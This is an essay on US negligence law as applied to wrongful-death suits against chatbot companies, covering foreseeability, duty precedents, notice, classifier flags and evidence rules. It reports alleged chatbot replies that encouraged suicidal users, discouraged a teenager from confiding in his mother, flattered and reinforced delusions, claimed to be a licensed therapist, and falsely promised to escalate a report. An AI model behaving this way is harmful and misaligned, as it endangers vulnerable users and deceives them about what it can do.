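A company is liable in negligence only if the harm was foreseeable, even when a chatbot's reply interfered with rescue. Lawyers can easily misunderstand each other about foreseeability because it comes up at three points in a case and means something different at each. A judge deciding whether the company owed a duty of care asks whether this general kind of conduct is likely to cause this general kind of harm. A jury deciding whether the company breached its duty asks how likely the harm was in the actual circumstances. Proximate cause depends on whether the injury came from the risk that made the conduct careless.

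### A truck beside the freeway

A California traffic case gives the clearest account of the difference. In 2004 a truck driver for the Ralphs grocery chain stopped his tractor-trailer beside an interstate to have a snack, in an area marked for emergency parking only. Adelelmo Cabral, who was driving home from work, veered off the road, hit the back of the trailer at high speed and died. Experts thought he had fallen asleep or become ill. A jury put 90 per cent of the fault on Cabral and 10 per cent on the truck driver, which left Cabral's widow with about $475,000. An appeals court overturned the award, holding that such a collision was too remote to foresee and that Ralphs therefore had owed Cabral no duty.

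In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the Supreme Court of California disagreed. It said a judge ruling on duty should ask only whether people can generally expect that a car leaving a freeway may hit a vehicle parked beside it. The truck stood 16 feet from the nearest lane, but the duty ruling would be the same at 6 feet or 26, and whatever Cabral's reason for leaving the road. The jury should weigh these details when it decides who was careless and how to divide the fault. A judge who bases a duty ruling on them risks taking over the jury's job.

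To decide duty in a chatbot case, the judge might ask whether a company that offers the public intimate, months-long conversations should expect some replies to push suicidal users towards harm. The user's age, the number of alarming messages and the exact words of the reply would then bear on breach. A company's argument that it could not have foreseen a particular user's death would therefore be weak on duty, though it might persuade a jury.

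The court discussed an earlier case, *Bryant v. Glastetter*, that illustrates proximate cause. Police had arrested a drunk driver at the roadside, and a passing vehicle then killed the tow-truck driver who came for her car. Drunk driving is careless because drunk drivers hit people, but she had not hit him. Similarly, suppose the fifteen-year-old trips on the stairs and breaks his wrist while reading the chatbot's reply telling him to confide only in it. The reply was careless, but not because it might make someone trip. The court called it "debatable" whether a judge should decide such cases as a question of duty or a jury should decide them as a question of causation.

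Some lawyers think foreseeability should play no part in deciding whether a duty of care exists. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, leaves foreseeability to juries because a small change in the facts can greatly change how much risk a person could have foreseen. California still treats it as a major factor in duty, as its Supreme Court has acknowledged.

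### How the *Garcia* court found a duty

Florida law at first seemed to be against Megan Garcia in her suit over her son Sewell's death. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida began with state decisions holding that nobody is liable for another person's suicide unless they owed that person a legal duty. A defendant can assume that duty by taking custody and control of the person, as a psychiatric hospital does. One of the decisions based the hospital's duty solely on the patient's confinement and the staff's ability to supervise and restrain him.

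Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell. She argued that Character Technologies' control over its app, which she said targeted minors, should count instead. The court said she had cited no authority for this, and it did not rely on any special relationship.

It turned instead to a general rule about people who create danger, which comes from the Supreme Court of Florida's decision in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992). Thomas McCain was injured when he struck a buried electrical cable with a mechanical trencher. A power company employee had marked where McCain could dig safely, and some evidence suggested that he was inside the marked area. A jury awarded him $175,000, but an appeals court ruled that the company could not have foreseen the injury.

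The Supreme Court of Florida reinstated the verdict. It held that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable "zone of risk" that threatens other people in general. Whether the specific injury was foreseeable is a question of proximate cause, which the jury normally decides. The court described duty as a minimal requirement "for opening the courthouse doors", but said the law does not impose liability for freak injuries that were "utterly unpredictable in ...".

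Drawing on another Florida case, the *Garcia* court also required that the defendant have been in a position to control the risk. A chatbot company meets this condition more easily than most defendants. Character Technologies could change its model, its age rating or the whole app, while a publisher cannot change a book that a reader already owns.

The court applied these rules in two sentences. It said the complaint was full of allegations that the defendants knew of the app's risks, and that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk they could control. They therefore had a duty to lessen the risk or see that someone took sufficient precautions against it. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, quoted the second sentence and expected the parties to return to the point at summary judgment, when the judge would look at evidence, but the case settled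 before they did.

Some of the allegations behind that ruling were quite general. For example, the court cited paragraphs about Google employees who worried that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a model's text. Their worry was about misplaced trust, not suicide. It may be enough to show a broad zone of risk, which is all that *McCain* requires for a duty, but it would be weak evidence that the companies should have expected a death like Sewell's.

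The court also doesn't explain in its order why the general rule applies to a suicide when the custody rule does not. The most likely explanation is that the custody cases concern people who failed to prevent a suicide, whereas Garcia accused the companies of creating the danger. Much of the older case law depends on that distinction.

### California's seven factors

The coordinated suits against OpenAI are in California, where the starting point favours plaintiffs. Since 1872 the state's Civil Code has made everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the Supreme Court of California applied that principle to a guest who had cut his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host knew about. It held that the host's duty did not depend on old legal categories of visitor. It also held that judges should make exceptions to the principle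 only where public policy clearly supports them, and it listed seven main considerations. To escape a duty, OpenAI would have to show that these considerations justify exempting a whole category of conduct.

The first question is whether the harm was foreseeable, and the companies' own precautions are evidence that it was. Developers train chatbots to offer crisis resources because they expect people in crisis to write to them. Courts have drawn this kind of inference before. In *Cabral*, the Supreme Court of California noted that a Ralphs manager had told drivers not to stop on the shoulder because he thought it dangerous. In *McCain*, the Supreme Court of Florida said that the power company's extensive precautions showed that it understood the risk or should have. The same precautions help careful companies when the jury considers breach.

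The second consideration is how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered an injury. The injury is beyond dispute when someone has died, but less clear when plaintiffs say that months of conversation left them deluded or dependent.

The companies have a better argument about how closely their conduct is connected to the injury, because the person's own act comes between the reply and the death. (Whether that act ends the company's responsibility is a question of causation.) The *Cabral* court found a duty even though the jury had put 90 percent of the blame on the driver who died. But he hadn't meant to hit the truck, and a judge may see a deliberate act differently.

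Moral blame depends largely on what a company knew and when. But a defendant can owe a duty without being wicked. The Supreme Court of California called stopping for a snack "hardly a heinous act" and still refused to exempt it from the duty of care. The policy of preventing future harm more clearly supports a duty, because the developer decides how the model is trained and one change can affect replies to every user.

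OpenAI's best argument is that a legal duty would burden the company and harm the community. If any missed sign of despair could lead to a lawsuit, a cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss sadness at all, or report users to the authorities on slight evidence. Lonely people would lose something they value, and some would stop confiding in anyone. The burden depends on how the judge describes the duty. A duty to prevent users' suicides would be crushing, but it would be much less demanding to take reasonable care that a chatbot does not praise a plan to die or talk a child out of telling his parents. Developers already train their models with the danger of praising such plans in mind.

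The last consideration is the availability and cost of insurance. Without verdicts in chatbot cases, insurers have little to base a price on, so this factor probably won't help either side much. Together, the seven considerations make a blanket exemption for chatbots unlikely. A court could more plausibly limit the duty to replies that make a user's position worse.

### The disc jockey and the rock album

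The radio contest case is the best precedent for plaintiffs, though the judge in the mushroom-guide suit declined to apply it to a book. The Los Angeles station KHJ, which had nearly half of the area's teenage audience, offered cash to the first listener to reach its disc jockey at each stop. Two teenagers missed one prize and followed him towards the next, at speeds of up to 80 miles an hour, until one of them forced another motorist off the road.

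In *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc* (1975), the Supreme Court of California unanimously upheld the radio station KHJ's liability under a $300,000 verdict. KHJ had argued that nobody had been hurt in the contest before. The court answered that this "confuses foreseeability with hindsight", since it would mean that the first victim could never recover. The disc jockey admitted he had noticed cars following him from stop to stop. KHJ also argued that it was entitled to assume its listeners would drive carefully, but their reckless reaction was the hazard that made the broadcast negligent.

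The court then distinguished misfeasance from nonfeasance, a distinction *Garcia* seems to depend on. Misfeasance means making someone's position worse, and the standard is ordinary care. A defendant who merely fails to help has committed nonfeasance, and is liable mostly where a special relationship exists. This explains why plaintiffs describe even a chatbot's failure to react as a feature of the product.

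Companies can cite *McCollum v. CBS, Inc.* (1988), in which the California Court of Appeal rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company. John McCollum, who was 19 and had serious emotional problems, had died by suicide while listening to Osbourne's music. The plaintiffs said Osbourne sought out troubled young listeners, sang about their problems in the first person and addressed them as "you". The court ruled mainly on free-speech grounds, but it also held that Osbourne and the company owed no duty. The court required "a very high degree of foreseeability" for such a duty because it would burden all artists, and found that the death was not a reasonably foreseeable result of making the records.

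The court distinguished *Weirum* because Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier, so there was no "real time" urging and "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners". A chatbot conversation can involve both. Zane Shamblin allegedly wrote to ChatGPT at about four in the morning that it was time to end his life. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that, according to the complaint, ChatGPT answered with a farewell telling him he had done well. Osbourne, by contrast, had no way of knowing that John McCollum was listening or what he was thinking that night.

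The comparison with the radio station is also imperfect, because KHJ's staff made the announcements themselves, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the reply to Shamblin, and perhaps nobody read it until after his death. This difference matters little for duty, because the judge considers the general kind of conduct, but more for breach, where the plaintiffs have to show that the company was careless in how it built, tested or monitored the system.

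*McCollum* is also a stronger precedent for Character.AI than for ChatGPT because people go to Character.AI for stories. A judge who worries about burdening novelists may require strong evidence of foreseeability before holding a company responsible for a tragic scene, and Sewell Setzer's last exchange with the Daenerys Character reads like one. But a Character that answers a user's plain statement that he wants to die is doing more than continuing a story, even if it stays in role.

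### Pastors and therapists

*Nally v. Grace Community Church*, also from 1988, is a harder case for plaintiffs. Kenneth Nally, 24, belonged to a large Protestant church in Los Angeles County and had talked with its pastors about his depression. In March 1979 he attempted suicide. In hospital he told two pastors he was sorry he had not succeeded, and they did not pass this on. He died less than three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

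In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the Supreme Court of California rejected a duty to prevent suicide for counsellors who are not therapists. Courts had imposed this duty only on hospitals and psychiatrists, and only toward their own patients. "Mere foreseeability of the harm or knowledge of the danger" did not create the special relationship that the duty requires. The court feared that a broader rule would stifle free and religious counselling and discourage people from seeking help.

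OpenAI could rely on *Nally* when the complaint is that ChatGPT failed to respond to a user's alarming statements. If pastors who knew of a suicide attempt had no duty to refer the man to a psychiatrist, it is not obvious why a general-purpose chatbot should have one. The case is less useful to OpenAI when the chatbot discourages a user from seeking help. Nally's parents also alleged that the pastors discouraged him from seeking professional care, but the pastors had encouraged or arranged many of his medical visits, and five physicians and a psychiatrist examined him in his last weeks. Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT advised him against opening up to his mother. If they prove it, they can argue that the chatbot made his position worse, which is misfeasance and doesn't require a special relationship. The court in *Nally* was also protecting "voluntary, noncommercial" help, whereas OpenAI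 sells subscriptions.

The decision leaves one possible basis for liability even for the silent replies. In a footnote, the majority declined to rule out liability for nontherapist counsellors "who hold themselves out as professionals". Justice Marcus Kaufman, joined by one colleague, thought the church had done so. Its counsellors had testified that they could treat depression and schizophrenia, and about half the people who came for counselling in 1979 were not members. He would have required the counsellors to recognise the limits of their competence and advise a suicidal person to see a doctor. He still agreed that the parents should lose, because the pastors had not breached that duty or caused the death.

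The Character that told Sewell it was a licensed therapist fits the footnote well. ChatGPT fits it less well if OpenAI tells users not to treat it as a professional, though the Shamblins try to strengthen the fit by claiming that it practised psychotherapy without a licence. Kaufman's modest duty would suit chatbots, since it requires roughly what a good crisis message already does. But it is not the law, because only two of the seven justices supported it.

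Plaintiffs may also cite *Tarasoff v. The Regents of the University of California* (1976), the best-known case on what a therapist must do about a dangerous patient. The Supreme Court of California considered a man who had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. The police learned of the threat, but nobody warned her, and he killed her. Her parents could sue the therapists for lack of reasonable care. Casebriefs' *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* explains that they could not sue the police, who knew of the threat but had no special relationship with her.

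*Tarasoff* is of limited use in suicide cases. The Supreme Court of California restated its rule in *Nally* as applying when a therapist knows that a patient is likely to injure someone else and can readily identify the victim. An appeals court had already refused to extend the rule to self-harm, in a case where parents said that a psychiatrist should have told them about their daughter's disclosures. The judges feared that patients would stop confiding in psychiatrists. A family arguing that ChatGPT should have alerted the parents is therefore asking for more than these decisions required of a psychiatrist.

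The same appeals court accepted, however, that a psychiatrist owes the patient reasonable care, even outside a hospital. Much of what the plaintiffs want from chatbots is closer to that duty. A chatbot can stop discussing a plan, urge the user to call someone or show a crisis line without revealing anything to anyone else. To rely on the psychiatrist's duty, plaintiffs would have to persuade a court that a user's relationship with a chatbot resembles a patient's with a psychiatrist. They would not need that comparison if they could show that the replies themselves increased the danger.

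### Danger to oneself and danger to others

The same chatbot conversations can endanger both the user and other people. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. He had spent hundreds of hours with ChatGPT, which allegedly reinforced his belief that people close to him were spying on him and trying to kill him. Adams's estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court (*Lyons v. OpenAI*). OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause *Lyons* because the two cases overlapped.

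The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on 13 April 2026. He thought the state case might not resolve the federal one. A failure-to-warn claim depends on the risk that the company knew or should have known about, and that "may not be the same risk" for Soelberg's violence towards himself as for his violence towards his mother, according to the passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. Seeborg was deciding only whether the two lawsuits could run side by side, so he did not rule on whether OpenAI had foreseen any harm.

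His distinction will still matter to both sides. Evidence that OpenAI expected suicidal users to write to ChatGPT does not show that it expected a deluded user to attack a relative. But if OpenAI persuades a jury that it could not have foreseen the killing, it may still lose on the suicide claim. The risks overlap where one tendency of the model, such as sycophancy, contributes to both. A plaintiff who can show that the company knew of that tendency can reasonably argue that it should have expected more than one kind of harm.

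Law360 reports that in the Florida State University case, where the danger was to other people, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned. OpenAI would struggle to say the same in many of the suicide suits, because the users allegedly told ChatGPT what they planned. It would have to argue that a message its system received, but no employee read, did not put the company on notice.

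If Florida law governs the shooting case, *McCain* also weakens OpenAI's argument on duty that it didn't know about the gunman's plan. The trial judge would ask whether offering ChatGPT to the public created a general risk of violence, not whether anyone could have foreseen this attack. That argument is better suited to breach or proximate cause. OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn is stronger. The widow's husband was a stranger to the company, and under a rule like *Tarasoff*'s she would have to show that OpenAI had a special relationship with the gunman and that the messages pointed to a likely victim.

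### Foreseeable at scale and in hindsight

The most serious objection to a foreseeability test is that it excludes almost nothing when a product has enough users. Some users will die by suicide, and some of those will have talked to the chatbot shortly before. A telephone company can predict the same about its callers. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because after a death a dark remark looks like a warning, although at the time it may have looked like a joke, a song lyric or a line from a draft novel.

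In *Florida Power Corp. v. McCain* (1989), the Florida Second District Court of Appeal ruled against McCain, quoting a 1925 opinion that a reasonable man does not "waste his anxiety on events that are barely possible". The law firm Marshall Dennehey says that courts often confuse the zone-of-risk test with proximate cause, and that a skilled lawyer can draft a complaint to fit the test. Goldman called the *Garcia* order "an extremely dangerous ruling for the entire AI industry".

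Even if a company owes a duty, the jury must still find that it acted unreasonably. In *Weirum*, the Supreme Court of California noted that virtually every act involves some conceivable danger, and that the law imposes liability only when the gravity and likelihood of the danger outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. If a chatbot helps millions of people, that usefulness weighs heavily against liability. This protection is limited, however, because the company must still pay to defend the case.

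Unlike a telephone line, a chatbot produces its own replies. The company therefore has to foresee that some of those replies will make suicidal users worse, rather than that some users will be suicidal. Goldman himself remarks that generative AI tends to tell people what they want to hear, so this type of "encouragement" is currently inherent in the models. Goldman means to explain the technology, but the remark also helps the plaintiffs, because a company can hardly be surprised by a tendency built into its product.

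Hindsight is also easier to correct for with software than with most products. In *McCain*, the Supreme Court of Florida suggested asking whether the same harm would be likely to recur if someone repeated the same act in a similar setting. Nobody can repeat the cable accident in that case a thousand times, but a developer can give its model the same conversation a thousand times and count how often it produces a dangerous reply. The count will show whether the reply was a fluke, though not how a particular person would react to it. The developer could have run a similar test before releasing the model.

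A company's objection that it has too many users to predict which ones are at risk is weakest when a user has said they intend to die. Such messages may be a tiny share of all those the company receives, but each one shows which user is in danger.

The argument that the harm was unforeseeable is still strong when the user gave no sign of being at risk. Mathias Habib's family says that ChatGPT steered him towards talk of suffering and death. Teenagers have talked about such things for centuries, mostly without harm, so his family will probably need evidence that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that months of such talk with its chatbot could endanger a healthy boy.

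## Establishing what the company knew

Lawyers call this kind of knowledge "notice". A company has actual notice of a danger it knows about, and constructive notice of one it should have known about, for instance because a careful developer would have run a test that revealed it. The chatbot cases also depend on whether the company had general notice, meaning knowledge that its product can harm some users, or specific notice, meaning knowledge that a particular user is in danger now.

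General notice helps show that a company should have tested for a danger, changed its design or warned the public, even if nobody there had heard of the person who died, but it can't show that the company ignored that person. A family that says the company should have stepped in on a particular night needs to show that it had specific notice, or give a good reason why it should have had it.

### The warnings in order

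The oldest evidence about what OpenAI knew dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, when the company was supplying its language model to Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI policy researcher, tested how the model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, quotes her as saying that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her colleagues argued about the issue in memos and on Slack, and some thought adults should be free to do as they liked. If those memos and messages survive, they are good evidence of actual notice, though they concern an older model in another company's app.

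The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed to be true the allegation that Google refused in 2021 to release LaMDA, the model that Character.AI's founders had worked on at Google. The refusal is strongest as evidence against the founders, who had asked for the release and presumably heard Google's reasons. But "safety and fairness" policies cover many things, including offensive remarks, and nobody had to show that suicide was one of Google's concerns.

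In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after talking for about six weeks with a chatbot on Chai, a companion app. His widow blamed the chatbot. A single family's account could not establish that the chatbot caused his death. But the report appeared a few weeks before Sewell Setzer downloaded Character.AI, and after it a company selling artificial companions could hardly claim that no one had considered the risk of a chatbot contributing to a user's suicide.

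OpenAI began studying its users' attachment to ChatGPT in autumn 2024. Its staff and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed more than 4,000 survey responses and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, so the result doesn't prove harm, but OpenAI could see from it which users to look at. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that the emails "got it on our radar".

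On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Trial users had preferred it and come back more often, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had said it felt off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because of loud complaints about flattery. Edelson PC's complaint for the Raines quotes the company's explanation that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous." In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. From then on it had actual notice of sycophancy as a safety problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman described the restored version as too flattering as well.

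OpenAI arguably had constructive notice much sooner. It had no finished test for sycophancy when it released the update, but Anthropic had been testing for it since 2022, according to Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users*. A developer that doesn't run a test its rival has used for three years will struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

The statement that plaintiffs quote most came on 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." It explained that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many messages, give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so it knew before that day, but it didn't say how long before. The Raines say the company had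 been hiding the flaw. Internal test results and emails would show when OpenAI learned of it.

The Raines also point to a technical document that OpenAI published earlier that month. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a test about self-harm instructions that used single messages, but 73.5 percent on conversations with several exchanges. The Raines infer that OpenAI relied almost entirely on the single-message test before release. If they are right, OpenAI may not have known about the weakness in May 2024, but it was selling a product for long conversations that it had tested mainly on single messages.

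Plaintiffs in cases over later deaths will have more evidence of what the company knew, including the attorneys general's letter of December 2025. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that its testers had discussed suicidal thoughts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and received no alerts. OpenAI replied that most of the tests had probably ended before the alerts became active, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Even if that is so, OpenAI now knows that alerts may not work for some hours after a parent links an account.

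### A million people a week

OpenAI published the best-known figure on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

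ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million people, the number the Australian Psychological Society also reached. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably appear week after week. OpenAI warned that the estimate might change materially as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have published a newer one. OpenAI's May 2026 post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* called such cases rare but gave no percentage. If the share has stayed the same, every further 100 million weekly users would add 150,000 people.

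Since that October, OpenAI has been unable to claim that it didn't expect suicidal people to use ChatGPT. But the figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of the 1.2 million users. Suicidal thoughts can have causes other than chatbots, and some of those users may have received the reply they needed.

The model's replies bear more directly on the legal issue. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's automated graders judged 91 percent of the new model's replies acceptable, against 77 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the 9 percent failure rate shouldn't be applied to 1.2 million people. But a company with that result knows that some dangerous replies still get through. Anthropic also found failures. Its model Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single messages that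 involved clear risk, but in only 86 percent of longer scenarios. The two tests used different scenarios and standards, but a developer reading the results would know to test long conversations.

### The flags in Adam Raine's chats

None of this shows that OpenAI knew about Adam Raine. For that, his parents rely on the company's safety classifier. They allege that OpenAI's systems scored every message and image he sent, and they give these counts for September 2024 to April 2025:

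- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, against ChatGPT's 1,275.
- The classifier flagged 377 messages for self-harm content.
- Of those, 181 scored above 50 percent confidence and 23 scored above 90 percent.
- Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

Fewer than half the flagged messages scored above 50 percent, and about 6 percent scored above 90, so OpenAI's lawyers can argue that most of the flags were weak. The rise over four months is harder to dismiss, as is the parents' allegation that ChatGPT's memory had stored Adam's age and his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline".

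A score of 90 percent means that the software rates a message as very likely to be self-harm content. It doesn't measure the chance that the writer will attempt suicide, and the writer may not even be talking about himself. Anthropic designed its classifier to flag fictional scenarios about suicide as well as real distress, because showing a helpline to someone writing fiction does little harm. A low score also can't show that a user is safe. The Raines say that the last photograph Adam sent, hours before his mother found him, scored 0 percent, although the conversation around it left little doubt about what he intended. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its classifier sometimes underestimated the severity of what it scored.

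The parents also have to show that someone at OpenAI knew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and that it was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. Both accounts can be true if software produced scores that nobody looked at. Courts ordinarily treat a company as knowing what its employees learn at work, but it is not settled whether a company also knows about a score in a database that no employee has opened. Discovery should show whether the scores existed while Adam was alive, who could see them, and whether a high score was supposed to trigger any action.

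His parents also argue that, even if nobody at OpenAI read his messages, the company could have analysed whole conversations, which would have revealed growing isolation and a timetable. This is a claim of constructive notice. OpenAI's existing review system supports it, since the August post said that the company already sent conversations to human reviewers when a user seemed to be planning to harm someone else.

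A user who tells the chatbot about a danger has not necessarily told the company. Allan Brooks, a Canadian, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged, then told it that he needed to report what had happened. It replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, one of its former safety researchers, that ChatGPT could not do this, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. When Brooks wrote to the support team, he got several automated messages before he reached a person. An email to support from a frightened parent would be much better evidence of specific notice than anything typed to the chatbot, if someone read it. Under Anthropic's written procedure for such reports, staff assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is.

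### Why most alarms are false

OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to dispute that every flag is a warning. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can produce more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI made this point in a footnote to its October 2025 post, comparing its classifier to a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

By its own estimate, 0.15 percent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, or 1,500 in every million. If a classifier caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would flag 1,350 people who are at risk and 9,985 of the other 998,500. Only about 12 percent of the people it flagged would be at risk.

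The company can make the classifier stricter, but it will then miss more people:

| Per million users | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of at-risk users caught | 90% | 60% |
| Share of other users wrongly flagged | 1% | 0.1% |
| At-risk users flagged | 1,350 | 900 |
| At-risk users missed | 150 | 600 |
| Other users flagged | 9,985 | about 1,000 |
| Flags that are correct | 12% | 47% |

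With 800 million users, the sensitive setting would flag about nine million people a week. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers. The strict setting would miss 480,000 people showing signs of planning suicide.

According to the Raines' complaint, OpenAI's software can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8 percent accuracy. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if 0.15 percent of users are at risk, a program that never flagged anybody would classify 99.85 percent of users correctly.

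But the example describes a single flag, and Adam allegedly had 377. In the sensitive setting, a second flag would raise the chance that the user is at risk from 12 percent to about 92 percent if the two flags were independent. Flags from the same user usually aren't independent. For example, someone writing a novel about suicide will set off the classifier every day for the same innocent reason. A long run of flags is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, but it is still much stronger than one flag, and a person who read a few of the messages could usually tell a novelist from someone at risk. A jury might reasonably forgive OpenAI for missing the first flag in December. By April, when there were more than 20 a week, the possibility of false alarms would be a poor reason for not reviewing the messages.

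### Before, during and after the conversation

Evidence of notice counts only against decisions the company could still have made differently. A claim that OpenAI should not have released GPT-4o in the form it did depends on what the company knew, or could have found out, by 13 May 2024. Krueger's tests and the Belgian report came earlier. The Raines also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch a day before Google's event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. If they prove this, it will be harder for OpenAI to plead ignorance of what longer testing would have found.

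OpenAI can change ChatGPT at any time, so what it learned between the release and the last conversation also counts. In Adam's case, this covers the study of heavy users, the March 2025 emails and the flags. The emails are weaker evidence than they look, because their senders wrote about cosmic revelations rather than suicide.

Adam died on 11 April 2025. The flattering update, the August statement and the October estimate all came later, so they can't show by themselves that OpenAI ignored a warning about him. The May account of sycophancy also came after Adam's death but before Zane Shamblin's that July, so Shamblin's parents can treat it as a warning. A judge handling the coordinated cases will have to keep telling juries which documents they can treat as warnings in each family's case.

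A later statement can still show what a company knew earlier. OpenAI's August post does, because it describes what the company had already learned. The October estimate is less useful as evidence of earlier knowledge, but it shows that OpenAI could count suicidal users once it tried, and a plaintiff can ask why it had not tried sooner.

### Later fixes as evidence

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety measure that the defendant took after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule for negligence. One reason for these rules is that companies might put off repairs if plaintiffs could use them as evidence. Another is that a repair doesn't prove earlier carelessness, since careful people also improve things that were reasonably safe. OpenAI introduced parental controls after Adam's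 death, but his parents can't use them to prove that the company had been careless without them.

The rule still allows a plaintiff to use a later fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes it. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into another for a limited time. It reported that in tests spread over several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 percent. If OpenAI told a jury that no chatbot could connect warnings across separate chats, a plaintiff could cite the summaries in response. The company could still reply that they were not feasible in 2024.

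California also differs on strict liability. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that the exclusion does not apply to strict liability claims. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of one repair from a jury. The families in the coordinated state cases may therefore be able to use a later fix to prove a design defect, though the judge would tell the jury to ignore it when deciding negligence. In *Lyons*, the murder-suicide case before a federal judge, Rule 407 would probably exclude the same fix as proof of either.

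The rule covers measures, and many courts do not extend it to a company's statements or the findings of its investigations. The August post includes an acknowledgement that safeguards can weaken and a list of planned improvements. A judge could let the jury read the acknowledgement and redact the list. The rule also does not exclude a fix made before the death at issue, even if the fix followed an earlier death, so the safety summaries of May 2026 are fair evidence in a case about a death that June.

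### Does liability punish the companies that look?

The Raines can count 377 flags because OpenAI built a classifier. A rival without one would have no such numbers to hand over, and its lawyers might advise against building one. If flags become the main evidence of fault, a company could protect itself by switching off its classifier or deleting the scores, which would make users less safe.

The law partly addresses deliberate ignorance through constructive notice, which makes a company that chose not to look liable if a reasonable company would have looked. But the plaintiff has to persuade a jury that monitoring was a reasonable precaution and that it would have caught the danger to this user in time, which is much harder than reading out a list of scores. Companies therefore still have an incentive to stay ignorant, at least until monitoring becomes so common that its absence looks careless.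 That may be happening, since OpenAI and Anthropic both now scan for signs of self-harm, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not do so before.

Courts could weaken the incentive by basing liability on how a company responded to a flag, given how reliable the flag was. If one flag in eight is correct, showing a helpline banner is sensible because the other seven people lose almost nothing. The model can also answer more carefully. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was beginning to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a model that applies its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Sending police to eight homes because one person is in danger would be harder to justify. A company that takes minor steps on weak evidence and intrusive ones only on strong evidence should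 have a good defence, even if it sometimes guesses wrong.

A duty to go further reduces users' privacy, because somebody has to read the messages. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Altman has said that such conversations should be as private as those with a therapist (Smith, 2025). But therapists can generally break confidentiality when a patient's life is in serious danger.

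Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports from leaked documents that people read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models. This also weakens the company's privacy argument, because it can't easily claim that reading chats to prevent a death is unthinkable when it lets people read them to improve its product. A reviewer who sees that an identifiable user is about to die also gives the company actual notice. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages, so OpenAI may sometimes learn of the danger too late to act.

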